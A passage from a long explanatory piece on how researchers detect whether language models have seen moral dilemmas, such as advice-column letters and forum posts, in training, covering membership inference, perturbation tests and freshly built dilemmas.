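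Most of these methods also look for exact wording, so they are poor at detecting soft contamination. Duan and colleagues took texts from the training data and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. With the threshold set to falsely flag 10% of ordinary unseen texts, the reference-model test flagged only 4% of the altered scientific papers and 8% of the altered Wikipedia passages, which is less often than it flagged text the model had never seen. The article on 24/7 Wall St. changes far more than 5% of the trust-fund letter.

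### Pooling an author's work

A test that is too weak for one letter may still work for many letters together. Suppose seen texts score 0.18 standard deviations higher on average than unseen ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.55. With 20 texts in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.32 standard deviations, so a gap of 0.18 could easily be chance. With 500 in each group, the standard error falls to 0.063, and the gap is almost three times the standard error.

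Maini and colleagues designed a method called dataset inference for authors who suspect that a developer has trained a model on their work. The author supplies published texts and comparable unpublished ones, such as drafts, that the model can't have trained on. The tester splits both groups in half. For each text in the first half, the tester calculates many membership scores, then fits a simple formula that gives the most weight to the scores that best separate published from unpublished work. The tester then applies the formula to the second half and uses a t-test to check whether the average results for published and unpublished texts differ by more than chance would explain.

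The researchers tested this on Pythia models, using parts of the Pile that the models had trained on and parts that developers had held out. The test distinguished the two for every type of text, with p-values below 0.1. It raised no false alarms when comparing two held-out groups, where all p-values were above 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, though, because a well-calibrated test would wrongly flag one clean column in ten on average.

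Dataset inference needed about 1,000 passages. At three or four passages per reply, a columnist would have to supply 250 to 330 replies, or five to six years of a weekly column, along with plenty of unpublished work. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) extended dataset inference to single documents and collections of documents. They argue that membership inference works on language models, but only when the tester examines multiple documents together.

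Suitable controls for a column are hard to find. Appiah's rough drafts would differ from his published replies because they are unedited. Letters that the newspaper rejected might be duller or less clear than those it printed. Replies written after the cutoff would bring back the date confound. The best controls would be finished replies that the newspaper edited in the same years but never printed, and no newspaper is likely to have hundreds of them. Even a successful test would show only that the developer had used the column, not which letters it had used.

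### Adding another letter to the prompt

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure what happens when the model receives an extra example. Their method, CoDeC, calculates the average log-probability of an item alone, then again after another item from the same collection:

Δ = average log-probability after the other item − average log-probability alone

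CoDeC score = share of items for which Δ is below zero

If a model has never trained on "The Ethicist", seeing one letter from the column should help it predict the style of the next, so Δ should usually be positive. If it has trained heavily on the column, the extra letter adds little information and may disrupt what the model has memorised. The score is the percentage of letters that become less probable when another letter is shown first, so 85 out of 100 gives a score of 85%. The researchers treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most collections that the models had not trained on scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, especially when their items had little in common.

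In tests on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen collections with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.76 for average loss and 0.79 for Min-K%. About 100 items were enough for a stable score. The unseen collections were mostly newer benchmarks, news and websites, so they differed from the seen ones in date and type as well as membership. To avoid this problem, the researchers also fine-tuned four models on chosen collections, and the scores for those collections rose above 90% each time.

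However, CoDeC can't tell which letters in an advice column a model has seen. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the questions it had not seen also scored as highly contaminated. When OLMo 7B was trained, scores for its training collections rose sharply within about the first 2% of training, long before the model had processed most of the texts in them. The score therefore largely reflects familiarity with a type of text. The researchers acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a particular collection was in the training data.

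In a comparison with Appiah, a high score might only mean that the model had trained on many of his older columns and learned how the letters and replies usually read, even if it had never trained on the 50 letters in the study. A low score would be more useful, since it would suggest that the model had not trained heavily on the column.

### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning creates a different problem. The model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable instead of teaching the model to reproduce a given text. A test question can therefore be used in this training without its wording or the official solution becoming more probable.

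Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, look for signs that the model has settled on one way to solve a problem. Their method, Self-Critique, has the model solve the problem, then gives it that solution and asks for a different one. For each token of both answers, the tester calculates the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was:

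entropy = −[sum of p × log p over all possible next tokens]

The entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if it gives two tokens a probability of one half each. The tester calculates the cosine similarity of the two entropy sequences and multiplies it by the shorter answer's length divided by the longer one's. A high score means that the model's uncertainty changed in much the same way over both answers, even though the model was told to try something else.

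The researchers trained models on half the problems from each of four sets, two of competition maths and two of logic puzzles. Self-Critique averaged an AUROC of 0.70 for a general Qwen model and 0.64 for a DeepSeek maths model. Average loss and Min-K% scored between 0.42 and 0.53. CDD, which compares repeated answers, scored 0.51 and 0.50. The maths results are uncertain because each competition set has only 30 problems, 15 seen and 15 unseen. An AUROC of 0.72 on so few problems has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.18.

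The study did not test advice. If developers used a letter in the rating stage, its wording and the columnist's reply might leave little trace in the model's probabilities, as with the maths problems. But Self-Critique could give false alarms, because a chat model that discusses every dilemma in the same measured tone might show similar uncertainty in both answers to a letter it had never trained on.

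Reinforcement learning can also hide contamination from an earlier training stage. Wang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning on test questions raised a model's scores by an average of 8.8 points, tested whether ten detection methods could find those questions. They used half of each of six benchmarks for the contamination and kept the other half as unseen controls. After fine-tuning, a version of LiRA had an average AUROC of 0.89, and detection by average loss had 0.75. A short stage of reinforcement learning on clean questions lowered these to 0.80 and 0.61, and detection kept getting harder as this training continued.

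The contaminated model kept most of its advantage. After both stages it answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for a model put through the same stages with only clean data. The researchers attributed the drop in detection largely to clipping, a common rule that limits how much one answer can change the model in a single update. When they removed clipping, average loss detected contamination almost as well as before the reinforcement learning. Further fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination either.

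In another experiment, they took models that were already good at step-by-step reasoning and fine-tuned them on test questions and worked solutions, with no further training afterwards. One model's average score rose from 48% to 60%. Detection was close to chance for most methods, and LiRA's average ranged from 0.52 to 0.66 across four models. Training had also raised the probability of the models' answers to similar questions they had not seen, which left little difference to detect.

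Reinforcement learning is now a routine part of training, so finding no contamination in a current model is only weak evidence that a letter wasn't in the training data. Testing versions from before the reinforcement learning would be more informative, but the developers of most commercial models don't release them. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers publish more of these intermediate versions.

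### When the provider withholds probabilities

Most of these tests require the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies. Commercial services often reveal only the few most probable tokens at each step, or none. In 2024, Ye and colleagues recovered the missing probabilities from OpenAI's models by using a setting that let users make a chosen token more likely. They increased it until the token appeared among the most probable ones, then calculated the token's original log-probability from the size of the increase. They could repeat this for each token in the text. The method depends on a feature that the provider can restrict or remove.

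Self-Critique needs less information because it uses only the model's own answers. When Tao and colleagues used just the three most probable tokens at each step, its AUROC on one maths set fell only from 0.72 to 0.70.

If a provider reveals no probabilities but lets customers fine-tune a model, a tester can use the method in *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025). The tester fine-tunes the model on some of an author's texts and measures how much its output changes on the rest. In the paper's experiments, the change was larger when the model had already been trained on the texts. To test a column, the tester would also need to run the method on comparable texts that the model couldn't have seen.

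*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes another method that uses only the model's output. It works on whole datasets and fails if the developer trained on less than half of the texts. This could easily happen with a column behind a paywall, if other sites had reprinted only some of the letters. For disputes, Maini and colleagues suggest giving a court or another trusted party access to the probabilities so that it can run the test for the author.

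Even a correct finding of membership would not show that a model's answer depended on memory. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. But none of the 713 was practical to extract. Even for the easiest one to extract, a tester would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of getting the model to reproduce the next 50 tokens.

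GPT-4 made one of Appiah's points about the trust fund without having seen his reply. A newer model trained on the reply could also have learned that point elsewhere, and the probabilities it assigns to Appiah's words would not show where it learned the point.

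## Rewriting the dilemma to see whether the answer holds

A tester who can't search the training data or read token probabilities can still rewrite an item and compare the model's answers to the two versions. If a model bases its advice on the facts of the trust-fund letter, the advice should stay the same when only the wording changes, but change when an important fact does. Researchers call such a controlled change a perturbation.

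An invariance test changes only morally irrelevant details, so the answer should stay the same. For example, the tester might move the man's age to the end of the letter or add that it was raining when he wrote it. A directional test changes a fact that decides the case, and the answer should change with it. Suppose the man adds that his spouse found the trust documents years ago and told him so. Appiah's advice to confess no longer fits, because the spouse already knows.

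| How the model reaches its answer | Same facts, new wording | Decisive fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the facts | Answer holds | Answer changes |
| Recognises the case and repeats a stored answer | Answer holds | Answer holds, wrongly |
| Recalls a stored answer only from the exact wording | Answer may change | Answer may change |
| Has never seen the case but reacts to phrasing | Answer may change | Answer may change |

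A model that repeats stored advice whenever it recognises the letter will pass every invariance test, and only a directional test can detect this. Invariance tests can show that a model's answers depend on wording, but they can't show whether memorisation is the cause.

### Familiar answers to altered cases

Haas and colleagues, who described the facsimile problem, propose a directional test in which a man donates sperm to his son so that the son and his wife can have a child. The arrangement resembles incest enough to bring the usual objections to mind, but most of them don't apply, because nobody has sex with a relative and the child's genetic parents are unrelated. A model that condemns the donation for the reasons that fit incest has answered the more familiar question about incest instead of the one it was given.

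*Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford course slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives two versions of such a case. In both, a man doesn't know he is infertile, and his father agrees to help the couple conceive. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with everyone's knowledge and consent.

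This pair changes two things at once. If a model's output condemns one version and accepts the other, the difference may be due to the sex, the secrecy or both. Adding two more versions, a secret donation at the clinic and an openly agreed sexual arrangement, would separate the two effects. The tester also has to decide beforehand which answer the altered case calls for. Some people object on principle to any donation within a family, so a model's output that objects to it isn't necessarily copied from a text about incest.

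*Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, 2025) used cases with less disputable answers. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where Nadkarni and Klang work, the researchers made small changes to lateral-thinking puzzles and well-known medical ethics cases and gave them to several commercial models. In one riddle from the 1970s, a boy is injured in a car accident with his father, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy—he's my son!" The answer is that the surgeon is his mother. The researchers' version stated that the surgeon was the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

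In another case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. The researchers changed it so that the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

These errors are better evidence of a stock answer than a changed verdict would be, because they include a refusal that the researchers had removed from the text. Random variation is unlikely to produce that. A tester could look for the same sign in advice. If the altered letter says the spouse already knows about the trust, but the model warns the man about how the spouse will take the news, the warning probably comes from the original letter or others like it.

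But both cases are famous, and a letter printed once may not have the same effect. Mount Sinai's use of "some" and "many" also leaves the failure rate unclear. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

Studies using puzzles give a better idea of whether newer models still make this mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions with different solutions. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones, often repeating solutions that no longer fitted. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine leading models on questions that sound like riddles but have a literal answer. All nine were less accurate on these than on genuine riddles. The problem persisted in mid-2026, at least for riddles. Neither study shows how often current models would make the transfusion error.

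*The Riddle Riddle* also offers two explanations for its results. The genuine riddles were probably in the training data, so the models could have recalled their answers. But the style of a riddle alone may make a model look for a clever answer, even if it has never seen the question. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a similar fault in medicine, where models stick to learned patterns when a question departs from the textbook case.

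Advice columns could teach a model a similar habit, such as telling anyone with a secret to confess. To detect contamination, testers therefore also have to alter letters the model hasn't seen. If the model overlooks the changed fact just as often in those, it is probably following a habit learned from the genre.

### Forum posts retold

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report the most detailed invariance test of everyday dilemmas in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 r/AmITheAsshole posts written between January and March 2025 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 11 altered versions of each. Four other models assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict.

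Each model judged every original post three times and every altered version once. The researchers removed a few cases in which a model gave three different verdicts on the original, leaving 129,156 judgments of altered posts. They counted a flip when the verdict on an altered version differed from the majority verdict on the original.

| Model | Surface edits | Changed point of view | Persuasive additions | Reported noise floor |
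|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the time of day, or added an irrelevant one. Gemini changed the point of view by rewriting the post in the third person or by removing the forum's jargon from the first-person account. The persuasive edits added remarks such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

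Most of these flips can't come from memorised posts. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, months before anyone wrote the posts, yet it had the highest flip rate when the point of view changed. OpenAI and Anthropic give training cutoffs in 2024 for their models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, although it issued an update in March 2025. If models flip this often on posts they haven't seen, a flip alone isn't evidence of contamination.

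The persuasive additions are not a clean invariance test, because a friend's opinion or a history of similar behaviour may be relevant. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which often made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. After Gemini replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the models blamed him. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, so the models did not simply favour narrators who sounded confident.

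Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits falls largely within the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its answer when asked the identical question again. But their floor is too high for this comparison, because it is the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous, while a flip compares only one new answer with a majority.

Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 95% of the time and a different one 5% of the time. Three runs will fail to agree about 14% of the time, but one further answer will differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. When a model's answers vary between two verdicts, a comparable floor is between a third and two-thirds of the reported one. That would put the overall floor at roughly 3% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably add two to five percentage points of flips. The 24.3% rate for changed points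 of view is far above either floor.

Several things could explain those flips. The third-person versions call the narrator "the main person", a phrase few people would use in a real account. Removing the forum's jargon may also remove a cue that the usual verdict favours the poster. The answer labels may have changed too, but this is unclear because the paper describes the instructions as tailored to each format in one place and identical for every version in another.

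### The format of the question

The researchers also changed how they asked for a verdict while keeping the posts the same. When the models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the same instructions to the system message, where developers usually set a model's general behaviour, changed 22.5%. This move changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

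Removing the instructions and letting the models respond freely had the largest effect, changing 55% of verdicts. In the full sample for this part of the study, the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The free responses mostly offered support and practical advice. Another model had to sort them into the five verdicts, and sorting errors probably account for some of the 55%. When two people sorted a sample with many ambiguous responses, they agreed on the exact verdict 66% of the time and on whether the narrator was to blame 89% of the time.

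The paper concludes that the format of the question matters more than any change to the story. The effects of format are large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The format tests used equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, so in half the sample GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and these verdicts flip most easily. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The format sample would probably have shown more flips than the full collection under any kind of change.

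Models that reason at length before answering were not much steadier. Four of them, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same sample.

Relabelling the options can also change a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. That study gave models tens of thousands of randomly generated pairs of outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Changing the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the valid answers from Llama 2 7B, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these changes may be random variation, because the models sampled their answers at temperature 0.6.

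Oh and Demberg also found that the earlier study had distributed the outcomes unevenly. The option that favoured the larger group came first about three times as often as it came second, so a model that always chose "Case 1" would have appeared to favour saving more lives. Once the researchers balanced the pairs, some models showed no clear preference on several of the moral questions.

These are all older models, and the largest was already steadier when the moral difference was clear. Oh and Demberg checked whether Llama 3.1 70B chose the same outcome across three formulations of a pair. It was inconsistent in 16% of cases on average when the only difference was between people and pets, and in 70% when the only difference was between men and women.

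A model has many more memorised verdicts to draw on for famous dilemmas than for the random pairs. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) revisits a report that GPT-4o was much less willing than a reasoning model to sacrifice one person for several in the trolley problem. When the prompt was reworded to avoid misleading framing and memorised answers, GPT-4o chose the sacrifice 99% to 100% of the time. Because the rewording was meant to address both problems, the change in GPT-4o's answers doesn't show which one caused the original result.

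A tester who rewrites a letter should keep the instructions, the labels and their order the same. Otherwise, the effect of a change in format could easily hide the effect of the rewrite or be mistaken for it.

### Stable answers

Newer models look steadier on a different measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) presents MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases that GPT-5.4 wrote for the study. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They then repeated the task with prompts that also contained an unrelated emotional story, someone else's chat history, or irrelevant details like those in Kilov and colleagues' earlier *Discerning What Matters*.

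The additions often changed how many features a model listed, but the features themselves stayed similar. The researchers compared the lists using embeddings, and the models' average similarity scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. Each model's lists for pairs of unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller and weaker model scored close to the range for unrelated cases in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least severe failures.

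A score above the level for unrelated cases mainly shows that the model is still discussing the same case. The average can also hide the loss of an important feature. If nine of ten features have matches at 0.85 and the decisive one has only a loose match at 0.60, the average is still 0.825. A stricter test would compare the scores with those for two separate lists of features from the same unaltered case.

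The researchers point out that a model that gave generic, template-like answers would also look perfectly stable. An advice columnist who told every reader to be honest and kind would pass this test too. Stability is evidence of good judgment only if the answers also change when a rewritten dilemma calls for a different one.

These results are consistent with the flips on forum posts. A model can list the same considerations each time but weigh them differently, just as two people can agree that a case involves honesty, privacy and money but disagree about who is at fault.

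### Checking that the case is still the same

All these tests depend on the quality of the rewrites. If a rewrite accidentally changes a morally relevant fact, a model is right to adjust its answer, but an invariance test will count the adjustment as a failure.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of the study's about 32,000 altered posts. Both judged that every post preserved the central conflict, and 94% passed all five checks, which included whether the text was coherent and natural. Even with no failures to preserve the conflict among 100 posts, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%, or almost 1,000 posts. For MORPH-1K, two experts agreed almost completely that the details added to 30 cases were irrelevant, but with a sample of 30, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%.

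MORPH-1K also uses an automatic check that accepts added details only if they lower the proportion of morally charged words. This can catch a rewrite that introduces a new theme, but it would probably miss a small change such as "she agreed to pay" becoming "she offered to pay", which could determine who is right in a quarrel about money.

Preserving the conflict may not be enough either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change in point of view can affect how responsible someone seems or how clear their intentions are. In one of their examples, an ex-boyfriend whom the writer calls "he" becomes "their partner". A careful reviewer could accept both versions as the same story, but people might judge them slightly differently.

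A stronger check would have one group of people judge the originals and another judge the rewrites. If people's verdicts shift as much as the model's, the rewrite has probably changed the dilemma itself. The same approach works for directional tests, where people's verdicts should move in the direction the tester expects.

### Comparing flips on seen and unseen letters

Because models flip on letters they have never seen, a tester who suspects memorisation has to look for additional flips on the seen ones. Some letters also flip without any rewriting, so the tester subtracts the noise floor from each group first:

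extra flips = (flip rate on seen letters − their noise floor) − (flip rate on unseen letters − their noise floor)

Suppose a model flips on 20% of seen letters and 14% of unseen ones after the same kind of rewording, and both groups have a noise floor of 6%. The difference after subtracting the floors is (20 − 6) − (14 − 6), or 6 percentage points. The equal floors cancel out here, but in practice the floor may be lower for seen letters because a recited answer varies little from run to run.

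With 50 letters in each group, the standard error is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 50) ≈ 0.075

The difference is therefore 6 points with a standard error of 7.5, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −9 to 21. A study of this size couldn't distinguish such an effect from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of letters needed in each group is

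(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.06² ≈ 610

A weekly column would take almost 12 years to print 610 letters. The calculation also assumes the noise floors are known. If the tester estimates them by repeating each letter once, and the errors are independent, each group needs about 860 letters. Forums can easily supply that many posts, but very few columns can.

Rewriting each letter several times would help somewhat. If the model's answer were equally likely to flip on every letter in a group, ten rewrites per letter would reduce the standard error from 7.5 points to 2.4. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that flips were concentrated in posts on which the model already wavered. The more the letters differ in how likely the answer is to flip, the less the tester gains from rewriting the same ones again.

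The effect may also be smaller than 6 points. Suppose a model recalls the crowd's verdict on a fifth of the seen letters, and rewording always breaks the recall. The model then has to judge those letters for itself, and it disagrees with the crowd on 30% of them. If the other letters flip at the ordinary rate of 14%, the overall flip rate is

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 14% = 17.2%

This is only about 3 points higher than for unseen letters, although the model recalled one verdict in five. If both groups had the same noise floor, a tester would need about 2,000 letters per group to detect the difference reliably.

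Contamination can also reduce flips. A model that recognises a letter despite its new wording may repeat a memorised answer, while its answers to unseen letters vary. If it recognises some reworded letters but not others, the two effects may cancel, so a difference of zero doesn't rule out contamination. A directional test on the same letters could help, since a model that recognises them should overlook changed facts more often than in unseen letters.

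The two groups must also be equally difficult. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9% of the time. For verdicts that blamed no one, the paper gives 54% in one place and 30.2% in another. If ten letters in every hundred had a verdict that blamed no one instead of the other party, the flip rate would rise by two to five points, depending on which figure is right. Subtracting the noise floor removes only part of this difference. The tester should therefore match the groups by verdict and, as with membership inference, check whether an older model that trained on neither group shows the same gap.

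### Rewriting as a remedy

Researchers who control the training can avoid the problem of matching letters by comparing a clean model with a deliberately contaminated copy on the same items. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to examine 20 ways of rewriting a test to remove a contaminated model's advantage. They fine-tuned ten models, with 3 billion to 34 billion parameters, on questions from five benchmarks.

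Each rewriting method gets two scores. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result. A good method needs to score well on both, because leaving the test unchanged gives perfect fidelity but does nothing about contamination, while replacing a maths test with a history test would give high resistance but no longer measure maths.

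Comparing results question by question reveals changes that a total score can hide. Suppose a clean model gets only the first two of five original questions right, and a contaminated model gets only the last two of the rewritten versions right. Both score 40%, but their results match only on the third question, which both get wrong.

These are some of the results for MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, after the milder of two kinds of contamination:

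| Change to the test | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions about relationships between the same concepts | 0.666 | 0.970 |

Light edits kept the test much the same but gave almost no protection against contamination. Heavier rewriting gave a little more but made the test considerably less faithful to the original. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve a question's meaning made the test significantly more resistant than the original on all five benchmarks. New questions based on the old ones were much more resistant on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but they often tested something different.

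Some rewrites also changed the correct answer, as when one method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a longer question about voting in the United States. An advice letter has no answer key to expose such a mistake. If a rewrite moves an inheritance dispute to a particular country, the advice may have to change with the law, and a researcher could easily miss this.

Some of the models that Sun and colleagues treated as clean may have been contaminated. They kept only models that passed three detection tests, but one of these, Min-K%, barely beats chance when the seen and unseen texts are comparable. This doubt doesn't apply to RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places that appeared too recently for any of the models to have trained on it. On RepliQA, translating the questions into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 and had a fidelity of 0.962. But every method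 tested on RepliQA, even the heaviest, had a fidelity above 0.95, so this benchmark may be poor at showing when a rewrite changes a question.

For moral dilemmas, the fidelity of a rewrite is the share of verdicts that stay the same on items the model has never seen. Qwen2.5, which can't have trained on the 2025 forum posts, kept 92% of its verdicts after surface edits but only 70% after a change in point of view. So the retellings most likely to disguise a post are also the most likely to change the verdict for reasons unrelated to whether the model has seen it. Russo and colleagues' neutral retellings may therefore account for some of the disagreement they found between models and commenters, who had judged the original posts.

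## Building dilemmas the model cannot have read

Rewriting an old dilemma enough to disguise it can also change what the dilemma is about. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the model on dilemmas that were never in its training data. They can collect letters printed after the model's training ended, use unpublished real cases, pay experts to write dilemmas, or have a model generate them.

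Most studies have reused fixed sets of cases. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025 and found that 66 used fixed sets, which newer models may have trained on. Only 14 used real cases.

### Letters printed after training ended

New letters to an advice columnist are easy to collect and come with a human reply. Terwiesch and Meincke used recent ones in 2023. Forums have far more dilemmas, and Russo and colleagues collected forum posts from late 2024.

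It is difficult to know when a model's training ended. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge is most reliable up to January 2025, but that its training data run to July 2025. A tester who used the earlier date would treat letters from spring 2025 as unseen, although the model may have trained on them. Because the data run to July, the model could also have trained on all of Russo and colleagues' posts.

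Testing a model's knowledge does not establish when its training data ends either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses questions about facts with known dates to estimate where a model's knowledge ends. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the estimate was September 2023, while OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024 and the model's own answer was September 2021. The estimate shows when the model stops answering reliably, but the training data could still include a few later pages, and a single page is enough to contaminate a letter.

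*Dated Data* (2024) reports that a model's knowledge of a particular source, such as Wikipedia, may stop well before the stated cutoff, partly because web crawls contain pages much older than the crawl itself. This does no harm to a tester who only wants unseen letters, but one who assumes the model has seen every letter from before the cutoff will misclassify some unseen letters as seen.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends using a model's release date as the boundary instead of its stated cutoff. The release date is safer because it comes after any fine-tuning done since the cutoff, and most providers don't change the weights of a released version. The provider can still add recent information to the model's hidden instructions. A weekly column also needs almost a year after the release to print 50 new letters, and by then the developer may have replaced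 the model.

The letters are unseen only for models released before their publication, and researchers sometimes forget how quickly this protection runs out. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses dilemmas from MoralChoice, a 2023 public dataset, partly because they are "novel" and so less likely to prompt memorised answers. That was a good reason in 2023, but a model trained in 2025 could have been trained on the whole dataset.

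New letters offer no protection if the model can search the web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* distinguishes three levels of leak: search results that identify the test, a page that gives the question and its context, and a page that gives the question with its answer. For a new letter, these could be a headline in the results, an article that retells the quarrel, and the column itself. The simplest precaution is to turn search off.

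### Real cases that nobody has published

Crawlers can't reach a case that exists only in a researcher's files, so private cases can stay unseen through several generations of models. A researcher might collect them from volunteers, a counselling service or a hospital ethics committee. Preparing them takes more work than using letters from an advice column. The people involved have to consent, and the researcher has to remove identifying details without removing facts that matter to the decision. Someone also has to write the human answer, because no columnist has replied.

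Private cases can also end up in training data. Someone who tells a researcher about a family quarrel may already have described it on a forum or to a chatbot. Anthropic states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include feedback, bug reports and other user data that people have allowed it to use. Testing a commercial model also means sending the case to its provider, so the researcher should check whether the provider keeps such requests or trains on them. If the researcher publishes the cases in a paper, later models can train on them.

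### Dilemmas and marking schemes from experts

Testers can commission dilemmas from experts and specify the facts, length and format. But experts are expensive, and they may base a new dilemma on a case they know from teaching or research.

*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest project of this kind, although its experts mostly wrote marking schemes for existing dilemmas. The researchers recruited 53 people who had training or professional experience in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds with doctorates. For 1,000 scenarios, they wrote 23,018 criteria for judging an analysis, such as whether it lists everyone affected. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for a serious fault, to +3, for an essential point. A second expert reviewed each scheme. If each scheme took an hour to write and an hour to review, the whole set would have needed 2,000 hours of expert work.

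The scenarios themselves are much less new. The advice scenarios come from DailyDilemmas, whose machine-written plots are based partly on Dear Abby and Reddit. Others come from a set of dilemmas for autonomous AI agents. Those labelled "expert written" draw on ethics papers, published case studies and cases for a student debating competition. A model may have trained on an earlier version of any of these plots.

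Memorising the marking schemes would help a model most, and the researchers planned to publish only half of them. They kept the other 500 cases private to limit contamination. A tester can send a private scenario to a commercial model without its marking scheme, so the scheme can stay unseen even if the provider keeps the scenario.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model judged whether each answer met each criterion. The main results cover the reasoning that models produced before their final answers, or summaries of it where developers kept the full reasoning private. On average, 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations logically.

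### Dilemmas from a generator

A model can write thousands of dilemmas in an afternoon, but their quality varies and their plots may be familiar. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, used templates to control what the model wrote. Their dataset, Off the Rails, varies three features of a dilemma:

- whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it
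- whether the harm would happen anyway
- whether the person causes the harm or fails to stop someone else from causing it

GPT-4 filled in the details of each story, such as the person, the action, the harm and the benefit. A program then assembled the sentences into eight versions of each story, one for every combination of features, which gave 400 test items from 50 stories.

In one story, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, but the work would temporarily deprive residents of a place they love. In one version, they keep the park if Noor does nothing. In another, they lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction. The rest of the text is the same, so a tester can see whether this fact changes a model's answer.

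The generator made mistakes that a tester would need to catch. GPT-4 could not reliably tell a means from a side effect when it wrote both versions together, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage. They then tested ten of the stories on 100 people, who found avoidable harm less acceptable than unavoidable harm, and harm used as a means less acceptable than harm that was a side effect. Both differences were small. Whether the person in the story acted or failed to act did not have the expected effect. Readers may have filled in facts that the story left out, such as the chance that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

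Generators are also trained on the same kinds of text as the models being tested. If GPT-4 writes a dilemma about a nurse and a new record system, the plot probably resembles many in its training data, so GPT-4 may handle it better than a letter written by a person. Using another company's model as the generator helps only partly, because companies collect much of the same text. Anthropic's training data also include synthetic text from other models, so a generated dilemma may resemble text that another model wrote for training.

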